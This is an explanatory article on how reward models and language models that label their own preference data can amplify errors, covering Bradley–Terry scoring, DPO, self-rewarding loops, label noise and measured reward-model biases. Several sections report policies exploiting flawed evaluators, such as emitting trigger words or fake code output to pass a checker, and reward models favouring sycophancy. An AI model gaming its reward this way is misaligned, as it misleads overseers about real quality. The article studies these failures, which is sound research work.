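# When reward model pseudo-labeling amplifies its own errors in preference training

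## How models come to label their own preference data

In preference training, a language model learns from comparisons between answers. This stage comes after pretraining, where the model learns to continue text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate good answers to instructions. In early systems, people read two answers and picked the better one. Now another model often does this, and in some methods the model being trained picks between its own answers.

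Semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few trusted labels and many unlabeled examples, was studied long before language models existed. A long-standing concern is that a model trained on its own guesses may become more confident in the wrong ones. In preference training, for example, if a reward model tends to mistake long answers for good ones, a language model trained on its judgments will write longer answers. If the next reward model then learns from those answers, its bias toward length can be even stronger.

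### From a comparison to a trained policy

Preference data consists of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two answers, with a label that marks one answer as preferred. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both answers may be wrong and that a model can still learn from the comparison. The policy is the language model being trained, which writes the answers. The evaluator is whatever decides which answer is better.

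Most methods turn comparisons into numbers with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the chance that answer A wins against answer B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 percent. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score has no meaning by itself.

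A reward model is an evaluator that learns such scores. Developers usually take a language model and attach a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. They then adjust the weights to minimize the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. Each pair pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down with strength 1 − P, where P is the probability that the model currently gives to the label. The strength is 0.1 when P is 90 percent and 0.9 when P is 10 percent. The loss does not depend on who assigned the label or whether it is right.

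The policy then trains against these scores. In reinforcement learning it writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximize is

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

Here the reference is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from it, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes this penalty as a guard against over-optimization, in which a policy drifts toward answers that score well but have little merit. So even when people provide every label, the rewards come from a model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) made the same observation in *Constitutional AI*, noting that in training from human feedback, people label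 tens of thousands of pairs and a model then replaces them.

Reinforcement learning of this kind is heavy. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models that the standard pipeline holds in memory at once. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

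π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, the best policy takes the reference's probability for answer y to prompt x and multiplies it up or down according to the reward; Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

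−log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

In DPO, the policy acts as its own implicit reward model, and an answer's reward is how much more likely the policy makes it than the reference model does. Lambert notes that the update is largest when this implicit reward ranks the two answers in the opposite order to the label. A wrong label therefore causes a large update if it contradicts the policy's current ranking, and a small one that reinforces the ranking if it agrees. DPO is still in use; *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a DPO stage immediately after supervised fine-tuning.

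### Why models supply the labels

A pseudo-label is a label assigned by a model and then treated as true in training. The model that assigns the label is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. When the teacher and student are the same model, or successive versions of it, the procedure is called self-training. In 1965, Henry Scudder analyzed a pattern-recognition machine that learned from its own decisions. In 1995, David Yarowsky used a similar loop to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words, starting from a handful of examples. Dong-Hyun Lee applied the idea to deep neural networks in 2013 under the name "pseudo-label".

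Lambert reports that most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods contain preferences generated by models. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o alone labeled the preference data for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For the institute's later open model, Olmo 3, a language model judged half of the pairs. The other half were not judged. Instead, the chosen answer came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, on the premise that the larger model writes better.

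The most obvious reason to have models label preference data is that it costs less. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that a human-labeled pair costs about $1.30, while a synthetic pair, including the cost of generating the answers, costs $0.0102 for general helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization. A thousand dollars buys 769 human comparisons or roughly 98,000 synthetic ones on helpfulness. At every budget where they trained on both, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. But most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which performance leveled off or fell. Human data overtook it on helpfulness for two of three base models, but only at $13,000, and never overtook it on summarization.

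Those results also rely on a model judge for the final win rates. Banerjee and colleagues checked that judge against two annotators, both from the paper's own team, on 50 comparisons per task. It agreed with each of them 66 to 78 percent of the time. The two annotators agreed with each other on 80 percent of the helpfulness comparisons and 60 percent of the summaries, so their judgments were not a firm standard. When the labeling model judged the same pair 32 times, about nine votes in ten went the same way, but this consistency does not show that its labels were accurate. Lambert calls synthetic preferences "low-noise and high-bias", meaning that they contain less random error, which averages out over many pairs, and more systematic error, which more data reinforces.

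Human comparisons are also slow to obtain. Lambert describes vendors who book their annotators weeks ahead and deliver in weekly batches. The model in training changes in the meantime, and comparisons are most useful when the answers come from a recent version of it. A lab that wants fresh labels after every update can get them from a model overnight.

The last reason for using model labels is that people judge some answers badly. Bai and colleagues wanted methods that would still work for systems at or beyond human level, provided the supervising model kept pace with the policy and kept to the intended goals. They had also seen systematic errors in human labels. In their earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the policy learned to dodge sensitive questions.

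### Four ways to close the loop, or leave it open

Methods differ in which model supplies the labels and which weights change as a result.

| Arrangement | Source of the labels | What trains on them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successor labeling | A reward model | The next version of that reward model |
| Fixed evaluator | An evaluator with frozen weights | The policy, directly or through a reward model |
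| Self-judging | The policy | The same policy |
| Alternating updates | The reward model, then the premise that the newer policy is better | The policy, then the reward model |

In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a reward model to label training data for its successor. They train the model on a small labeled set, then run it on a large pool of unlabeled pairs and mark the answer it scores higher as the preferred one. They add pairs with a confidence of at least 0.8 to the labeled set, retrain the model, and repeat the cycle. With a sixteenth of the original labels, three rounds raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, from 68.8 to 84.2 percent. A model trained on all the labels reached 86.2 percent.

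In this arrangement, only the reward model's own errors can feed back into training. When it confidently mislabels a pair, the wrong label enters the training set for the next reward model. The pool of answers stays fixed, so no policy generates new answers that exploit the error while the loop runs.

AI feedback usually means that a fixed evaluator labels data for a policy, and Constitutional AI is the best-known early example. Bai and colleagues had the policy write two answers to each of 182,831 prompts chosen to draw out harmful content. They then gave a separate feedback model, typically one with pretraining only, a multiple-choice question about which answer was better under a written principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The model's probabilities for the two options became the label. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about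 helpfulness, then used reinforcement learning to train the policy against the reward model's scores.

Errors here pass from the feedback model to the reward model and then to the policy. The feedback model never trains on anything downstream, so its mistakes cannot feed back into it. They can still accumulate in the policy, because reinforcement learning reinforces responses that the reward model overrates. When Bai and colleagues trained the policy for too long, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts.

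A policy may also pick up an evaluator's preferences on subjects that the labels rarely cover. The preference data for Tülu 3 contains almost no brand names, yet *How Language Models Learn Taste* found that DPO moved the model's picks toward GPT-4o's brand by 8 percentage points where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from the one Tülu's base model favored. The size of the effect is uncertain because the 90 percent interval runs from 2 to 14 points and the test used a later release of GPT-4o than the one that made the labels.

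Self-judging methods have no separate evaluator. In Self-Rewarding Language Models and Meta-Rewarding, both from 2024, the policy writes several answers, grades them in response to a prompt, and trains by DPO on the resulting pairs. The same weights that learn from a wrong grade then write and grade the next answers, so an error can feed directly into the next round. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, call this a self-confirming loop. They cite work by Tan and colleagues in which rewards tied to the model's confidence favored its most confident mistakes.

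In alternating updates, a policy and a reward model each help train the other. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the reward model first ranks the policy's answers and DPO trains the policy on the ranking. Then, for each prompt, the method pairs an answer from the new policy with one from the old policy, labels the new one as better, and trains the reward model on the pair. This label assumes that training improved the policy. If it didn't, perhaps because the policy learned to use a phrase that the reward model overrates, the pair teaches the reward model that the phrase is an improvement. A reward model's error can thus pass through the policy's answers into the reward model's next training set. A policy's bad habit can likewise pass into the reward model and then back into the policy's training.

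Shi and colleagues add two checks against this risk. They keep a policy checkpoint only if it beats its predecessor, and they drop pairs in which the new answer scores far below the old one. But both checks use scores from the old reward model, so they will tend to miss errors that model already makes. The policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares answers, still rose from 23.1 to 54.1 percent, compared with 47.2 percent for three rounds of DPO alone. That took only two policy updates, so errors had little time to compound.

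### What counts as amplification

Amplification means that something gets worse from one round of training to the next. A student that repeats its teacher's errors at the same rate has inherited them without amplifying them. There are three things to measure when testing for amplification.

One measure is the rate of wrong labels, which is the share of pairs in a round whose pseudo-label disagrees with a trusted label. Another is the evaluator's confidence in its wrong labels, which can rise even if no label changes. Suppose an evaluator gives 80 percent to the worse answer and then trains on that choice as though it were certain. By the formula above, the pair pushes the evaluator toward the error with a force of 0.2. If the label had stayed at 80 percent, the force would have been zero. Work by He and colleagues used all-or-nothing labels. Bai and colleagues found that labels that kept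 the feedback model's probabilities worked much better, at least when that model answered without first writing out its reasoning.

The remaining measure is the share of the policy's answers that the evaluator overrates. Because scores have no fixed zero, overrating is most cleanly defined by a comparison in which the evaluator prefers the policy's answer to a reference answer and a trusted judge does not. This share can grow while the evaluator stays frozen, since the policy keeps moving toward answers that score well.

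Each of these measurements needs a judge from outside the loop. Human judges are expensive, so *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* uses a much larger "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labels the data and smaller reward models learn from those labels, so the experimenters can compare the smaller models with the gold model.

A reward model's average accuracy can rise while its accuracy on some kinds of questions falls. He and colleagues also ran their loop on PairRM, a small ready-made reward model, without any labeled data. Over three rounds, its average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 58.0 to 70.1 percent, but its accuracy on the benchmark's hard chat questions fell from 53.3 to 43.0 percent, which is below chance. They attribute a similar drop in another model to length, because the ordinary chat questions favor longer answers and the hard ones favor simpler answers.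 If the same explanation holds for PairRM, the loop strengthened a bias toward longer answers that the model already had. Accuracy on the hard questions did not fall steadily, though. It was 43.2 percent after the first round, 38.4 after the second and 43.0 after the third.

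## Random and systematic errors in preference labels

Whether a larger pool of pairs would have fixed PairRM's trouble with hard chat questions depends on the kind of label error that caused it. A random error occurs with a probability unrelated to the features of the two answers, while a systematic error follows a feature, such as length. Both kinds can produce the same share of wrong labels, but only random errors average out over more pairs.

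### Two worked examples

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 70 percent of the time, and a faulty recording step then flips one label in five at random. A keeps 80 percent of its own votes and gains 20 percent of B's:

0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.62

In general, a flip rate of η turns a true preference p into η + (1 − 2η)p. This shrinks the distance from an even split by a factor of 1 − 2η, from 0.20 to 0.12 in this example, but A stays ahead as long as η is below one half. Flips also increase the number of labels needed to put A's share two standard errors above 50 percent, from about 21 to about 65.

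More data recovers which response is preferred, but not how strongly. If label errors reduce a 70 percent preference for A to 62 percent, the score gap under the Bradley–Terry formula falls from 0.85 to 0.49. A policy trained on the smaller gap with the same KL penalty will move less toward A than it should.

Suppose people prefer the longer of two answers 45 percent of the time, and an evaluator adds 0.4 to the log-odds of whichever answer is longer. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), which in the Bradley–Terry formula is the difference between the two scores. The true log-odds for the longer answer are −0.20, but the evaluator's are +0.20, which raises the probability of preferring the longer answer to 0.55 and reverses the ranking. A majority of 101 labels drawn with this probability picks the worse answer about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 picks it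 99.9 percent of the time.

This bias reverses the preference order only when the true preference for the longer answer is between 40 and 50 percent. Changing just 10 of every 100 labels, all in favor of the longer answer, raises a 45 percent preference to 55 percent. The random flips in the first example changed twice as many labels without reversing the order.

### Learning from randomly flipped labels

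Angluin and Laird (1988) proved in *Learning From Noisy Examples* that a learner can find the correct rule even when some labels are flipped at random. Their learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of them correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. If a share η of the labels is flipped, the correct rule disagrees with a share η of them, and a rule that is wrong on a share d of cases disagrees with η + d(1 − 2η). The learner therefore picks the correct rule once it has enough examples to detect this difference. The number required grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², which means 2.8 times as many examples at a flip rate of 20 percent as with no flips, and 25 times as many at 40 percent. Angluin and Laird also cite a proof by Kearns and Li that, if an adversary chooses the errors, no algorithm can guarantee a rule with a lower error rate than the training data for a wide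 range of problems.

Natarajan, Tewari and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, allowed the flip rate to differ between the two classes and gave a loss that corrects for it. With a single flip rate, the corrected loss is

[(1 − η) · loss(recorded label) − η · loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2η)

Averaged over the flips, this equals the loss on the clean labels. Applying the same operation to the first example gives (0.62 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.70, the true preference. On synthetic data, Natarajan and colleagues reached over 88 percent accuracy with 40 percent of the labels corrupted. The method requires knowing the flip rates, a requirement that *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the bottleneck for using such methods in practice. Some noise-robust versions of DPO likewise assume one noise level for a whole dataset.

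These guarantees assume that, given the true label, the chance of a flip does not depend on the example. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) points out that earlier work was restricted to this case. Labels from a model violate this assumption. For example, a reward model with a length bias errs mostly on pairs where the worse answer is longer.

Human labels don't have a uniform error rate either. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), disagreement is typically higher on complex or ambiguous prompts. This variation is less harmful than errors that favor one side, because a flip rate that rises with difficulty still preserves the order of the responses as long as it stays below one half on every pair. Errors that favor one side can reverse that order. A developer could still apply the correction of Natarajan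 and colleagues after sorting the pairs by the relevant feature, such as length, if they knew how often the evaluator erred in each direction, but developers seldom know which features to sort by.

Angluin and Laird thought their noise model suited settings where a reliable process selects the examples and a separate, noisy one labels them. Self-judging methods also differ from those settings because one model both selects and labels the examples.

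Experiments on reward models mostly support the theory for random errors. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels. The same scaling trend held with a slightly looser fit, and the theory predicts that the trend needs more comparisons to emerge when labels are noisy. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a growing share of labels with arbitrary ones. Accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4 percent with a quarter of the labels replaced, 72.2 percent with three quarters, and close to chance only when all of them were replaced.

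Heavy random noise in preference labels can cause a systematic error by leading a reward model to rely on a superficial feature such as length. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a set of human comparisons. The average score gap halved when swaps reached about 16 percent for a small DeBERTa model and 33 percent for the larger Gemma-2-2B. With half the labels swapped, the labels no longer indicated which answer was preferred, yet the scores were not random, and their correlation with length had risen from 0.16 to 0.39.

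### How a consistent shift reaches the policy

A systematic error in the ratings passes through two stages before it affects what the policy writes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) traces both stages with the Bradley–Terry formula. It hypothesizes that human raters may judge differently after hours of distressing material. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in that state, and the state shifts their probability of preferring one response by δ, the overall probability shifts by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.53.

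A reward model that fits this pair exactly learns a score gap of log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, where there should be none. Reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of the favored answer by exp(0.12/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. At β = 1 the factor is only 1.13, but at β = 0.1 it is about 3.3, so a tilt of three percentage points in the labels becomes odds of more than three to one in the ideal policy's output. For the 0.4 length bonus from the earlier example, the factor at β = 0.1 is about 55.

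The values of f and δ are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that preference raters shift in this way. But the algebra applies to any consistent shift, and a model that labels a whole dataset is the extreme case because every label carries its bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also calculate that a thousand raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, give about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure. This problem is worse with repeated votes from one labeling model.

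Experiments with automatic answer checkers show that random and systematic errors affect a policy differently. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic problems with an exact checker, then added errors to it. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under the clean checker. When the word was "python" instead, accuracy fell to 0.6 percent because the model began writing code-like text with made-up output.

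These outcomes depended on whether the policy could learn to produce the trigger and whether producing it interfered with solving the problem. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcomes. Systematic errors in the other direction did far less damage. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the policy learned to avoid that format, and training was only delayed.

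*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) finds a similar pattern across 58 studies. Random errors scale the learning signal by 1 minus the rate of false acceptances minus the rate of false rejections, which is again 1 − 2η when both rates equal η. Tolerance for these errors varies a good deal between models. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics test when the rewards on 40 percent of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9 percent without flips, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were flipped.

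### When the majority is wrong

Some methods replace the evaluator with a vote. The policy answers an unlabeled question many times, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Answers that match it count as preferred and the rest as rejected. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyze this procedure with DPO as the training method. Their bound, which holds with high probability, is

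R(f) ≤ R̃(f; S) + ½ E‖p̂(s) − p*(s)‖₁ + G_N

The left side is the trained model's average loss against the true preferences. On the right, R̃ is its loss on the pseudo-labeled sample S. The middle term is the average mismatch between the pseudo-label distribution p̂ and the true preference p* over pairs s. The last term, G_N, accounts for the limited number of pairs N. It shrinks as N grows, but the mismatch term need not. Because this is an upper bound, a large mismatch removes the guarantee without proving that the model will do badly.

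For questions with two possible answers, Wang and colleagues split the mismatch further. It is at most

α + e^(−2mγ²)

Here α is the share of questions on which the policy gives the wrong answer more often than the right one. The other part is chance variation in the vote, which depends on the number of sampled answers, m, and on γ, the smallest distance over all questions between the policy's chance of answering correctly and one half. If the policy is right 70 percent of the time on a question, the chance of a wrong majority is at most 8 percent with 32 samples and 0.6 percent with 64. If it is right 30 percent of the time, the chance of a wrong majority is at least 92 percent with 32 samples and 99.4 percent with 64. More votes make the label more stable in both cases, but it is impossible to tell from the votes alone which case applies.

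In the experiments, raising m from 16 to 32 and 64 on a set of competition problems made the pseudo-labels more stable and training smoother. Voting also raised accuracy where the policy was already fairly competent. With plain majority voting, one small mathematics model improved from 46.8 to 53.7 percent on those problems. It reached 55.9 percent with a variant that Wang and colleagues designed to update more cautiously when votes were divided.

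On AIME25, a much harder set, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at 0.8 percent accuracy and ended at zero. Almost all of its pseudo-labels were wrong throughout, while the share of its answers that agreed with the majority climbed toward 100 percent. All four methods tested collapsed on this set, including the cautious variant, which addresses only chance variation. A Llama model that started at 0.3 percent accuracy also collapsed.

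### Biases measured in reward models

A reward model may score long answers highly without being biased, because extra words sometimes carry extra information (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026). A fair test holds correctness fixed and varies only the suspect feature. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this for five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Four were at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa. All figures in the table are percentages, except the hedging penalty, which is in percentage points.

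| Reward model | Prefers a short correct answer to a wrong one | Prefers a long correct answer to a wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Sides with a user's wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 |
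| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 |

The length test used school math problems, and its long answers were padded versions of the short ones. DeBERTa has the familiar bias toward long answers. The four newer models are biased toward short ones, probably because their developers curated the training data to remove the bias toward length. A policy trained on their rewards could learn to be too brief.

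The hedging test put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. All five models usually scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, so they reward overconfidence. The last column covers sycophancy, the tendency to favor agreement with the user. It includes only questions that the reward model got right when the user made no suggestion, so an inability to recognize the right answer can't explain the result.

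Accuracy also depended on answer order. When Fein and colleagues moved the correct option between positions A and D in multiple-choice mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy was 27.7 points for DeBERTa and 7.6 to 17.2 points for the newer models. Model-specific style had a weaker effect. Rewards rose or fell with how typical a text was of a particular language model, with average correlations of about 0.1 and individual correlations of 0.2 to 0.4.

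Some of these biases correspond to a direction in the reward model's internal activations, which can be estimated and removed. When Fein and colleagues did this for length, AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on long correct answers rose from 56.2 to 75.5 percent. The method also worked well for hedging and partly for answer order. It did not work for sycophancy, because it also removed useful agreement with users who were right.

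Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider set of evaluators, including prompted judges, in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They separated bias from ordinary judgment error by counting only initially correct verdicts that became wrong after they added an irrelevant feature, such as a fake citation or attractive formatting. The rate of such reversals was 35.2 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10.2 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models.

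Part of that rate may be inconsistency, since verdicts also flipped from wrong to right. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1,087 verdicts went from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, a clear sign of bias. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the counts were 384 and 291. Accuracy on the unaltered pairs poorly predicted how often the added features would overturn correct verdicts. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 scored 83.1 and 83.0 percent on those pairs, but the features overturned 23.3 percent of one model's correct verdicts and 11.4 percent of the other's.

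## Confirmation bias when a model learns from its own labels

In semi-supervised learning, confirmation bias occurs when a model trained on its own predictions becomes more confident in the wrong ones. Researchers measured it in image classifiers several years before language models began grading their own answers.

### Early experiments with images

*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines confirmation bias as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels that the network predicted. Training on a wrong prediction increases the network's confidence in it, which makes the error harder to correct later in training.

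They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They kept the true labels of 500 images and let a network label the rest, replacing its pseudo-labels after every pass through the data. This plain version misclassified 52.4 percent of held-out images. A network trained on the 500 labels alone, with somewhat stronger image augmentation, misclassified 43.6 percent. The two figures come from different held-out sets, but they suggest that the pseudo-labels did more harm than good. With 4,000 true labels, the error was lower with pseudo-labels (11.4 percent) than without them (19.3 percent).

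Arazo and colleagues also measured how certain the network was when it was wrong. For each misclassified image, they averaged −log(p) over the ten classes, where p is the probability the network gave to a class. This average is 2.3 if the network spreads its probability evenly, and about 6.1 if it gives 99 percent to one class and splits the rest evenly among the others. Under plain pseudo-labeling, the average rose sharply during training.

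Two changes reduced the problem. The first was mixup, which discourages extreme confidence by training on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. The second was to include at least 16 truly labeled images in every batch of 100, where random sampling would have supplied about one. With 500 true labels, mixup alone cut the error to 32.1 percent, the extra labeled images alone cut it to 35.1 percent, and both together cut it to 13.7 percent.

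Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) argue in *Training from a Better Start Point* that the start of training matters most. They ran FlexMatch, a stronger self-training method, on a synthetic problem with two classes. Its final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 true labels per class, but much less accurate with 2. After the first 25 of 200 training steps, the method corrected few of its remaining mistakes. Supplying better pseudo-labels for a short period helped most at the beginning of training.

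### Why confidence rises without new information

A model computes a pseudo-label from its own weights and the two answers, so the label adds no information about which answer people prefer beyond what the weights and answers already contain. This follows from the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its source.

Unlabeled examples can still be informative. If photographs of cats and dogs form two separate clusters, unlabeled photographs show where the clusters are, and a few true labels are enough to identify which is which. This benefit comes from the photographs themselves and depends on the clusters matching the classes. But answers to a prompt may cluster by length or style as easily as by quality.

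A reward model becomes more confident when it trains on its own hard labels, because a hard label rounds its probability for the higher-scoring answer up to 100 percent. If Δ is the model's score for answer A minus its score for answer B, the loss gradient with respect to Δ has size 1 − σ(|Δ|), which is positive for every finite gap. Each training step therefore widens the gap in favor of the answer that already scores higher, even if that answer is worse.

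Arazo and colleagues used the network's probabilities as pseudo-labels instead of rounding them to hard labels, but the network still became more confident in its wrong answers. Their loss penalized spreading probability over several classes, which pushes the network toward certainty much as hard labels do.

Training on one pair also affects how the model scores other pairs, because it uses the same weights for all of them. If an evaluator mostly prefers accurate answers but makes scattered mistakes, a student that learns the general pattern may correct some of those mistakes. Self-training can reduce random errors in this way, but not systematic ones, because the student learns them as part of the pattern.

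### An example with quality and length

Suppose that q is the true difference in quality between two answers and l is the difference in length. Both are normally distributed around zero and independent of each other, with standard deviations s_q and s_l. The evaluator scores the difference as q + 0.5l, so it has a moderate bias toward length. It mislabels a pair when the worse answer is longer by enough to outweigh the difference in quality. The share of wrong labels is

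arctan(0.5 · s_l / s_q) / π

To see why, we can divide q and l by their standard deviations and plot each pair as a point. The points form a circular cloud. One line through the center separates the pairs by their true labels, and another separates them by the evaluator's labels. The mislabeled pairs lie in the two wedges between the lines, each with an angle of arctan(0.5 · s_l / s_q).

If the two spreads are equal, 14.8 percent of the labels are wrong. Suppose the evaluator is then retrained on its own hard labels, using the same large pool of pairs. The rule q + 0.5l already reproduces every label, so the student learns that rule again with larger scores. The error rate stays at 14.8 percent however many times the retraining is repeated.

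Retraining amplifies the evaluator's confidence without changing its rate of wrong labels. In one example pair, answer A is slightly worse than answer B (q = −0.4) and much longer (l = 2). The evaluator scores the difference as 0.6, which gives A a 65 percent chance of being preferred. If retraining multiplies all scores by five, the difference becomes 3 and the chance becomes 95 percent.

The evaluator's error rate changes when the policy changes. Suppose that after some training, the policy's answers vary half as much in quality and twice as much in length. The ratio s_l / s_q is now 4, and the share of wrong labels is arctan(2)/π, or 35.2 percent. The evaluator has not changed, and a test on the original pool would still show 85.2 percent accuracy. Halving the spread in quality alone would raise the error rate to 25 percent.

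These spreads are assumptions, but the mechanism is more general. As a policy improves, its answers to the same prompt may become more similar in quality, so a bias that does not also shrink determines the outcome of more comparisons. Making every answer longer by the same amount would not have this effect, because the evaluator compares answers with each other.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

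Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of self-judging in preference training in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers, selected because their grades matched human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a preference pair for DPO. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

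| Measure | Before self-judged training | After one round | After two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Agreement with human rankings (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model got better at writing and slightly better at judging, but most of its judging ability came from people. The examples of grading had raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1 to 78.7 percent, and two rounds of self-judging added only 3 points.

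Yuan and colleagues measured that agreement on a fixed set of human-written answers, which is like testing the evaluator on the original pool in the quality-and-length example. This test can't show whether the model became worse at ranking its own later answers, which were more than twice as long. They note that length may explain part of the rise in win rates, since GPT-4 was the judge. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, members of the team also judged the later versions to be better.

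Training with a biased evaluator can really improve answers while also making them longer. In the example with equal spreads, suppose the policy writes four answers and training moves it toward the one with the highest score. On average, that answer is 0.92 standard deviations better than a typical answer and 0.46 standard deviations longer.

Gains were smaller on tasks with checkable answers. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17, and the score for writing, humanities and similar subjects from 8.55 to 9.10. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent. Yuan and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to their prompts, which contained little reasoning. They ran the loop in a single setting, stopped after two rounds of self-judged training, and left open whether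 the model could learn to exploit its own grading.

### CREAM and agreement between versions

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) ran a similar loop for longer on smaller models, with about 7 billion parameters. These models graded answers poorly when prompted, so the researchers scored answers with DPO's implicit reward instead, using the initial model as the reference.

Self-rewarding can be described as two alternating steps. The labeling step keeps the weights fixed and picks the labels that minimize the model's own DPO loss, which are always the labels that match its current ranking. If the implicit reward is 0.6 higher for answer A than for answer B, the loss is 0.44 if A is labeled as preferred and 1.04 if B is. The learning step then keeps the labels fixed and changes the weights to reduce the loss further.

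Wang and colleagues prove that this procedure converges. Neither step can increase the loss, and the loss can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. The proof doesn't use true preferences. A model that always prefers the longer answer could get the loss as close to zero as one that always prefers the better answer. The theorem therefore guarantees that the model comes to agree with its own labels, but not that they are accurate. The proof also needs a fixed pool of answers, because a new policy generates new answers, which changes the average that the loss measures.

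CREAM's remedy is to soften the labels when successive versions of the model disagree. The current and previous versions each rank five answers to every prompt. The consistency rate C is the share of answer pairs that both versions put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The model then trains on

C · loss(own label) + (1 − C) · loss(reversed label)

This loss pushes the probability of the chosen answer toward C instead of 1. At C = 0.92, training stops widening the score gap at about 2.4. The method's rationale applies to individual pairs, since versions should disagree most about answers of similar quality. But the published algorithm uses the average, so it softens every pair in a round by the same amount.

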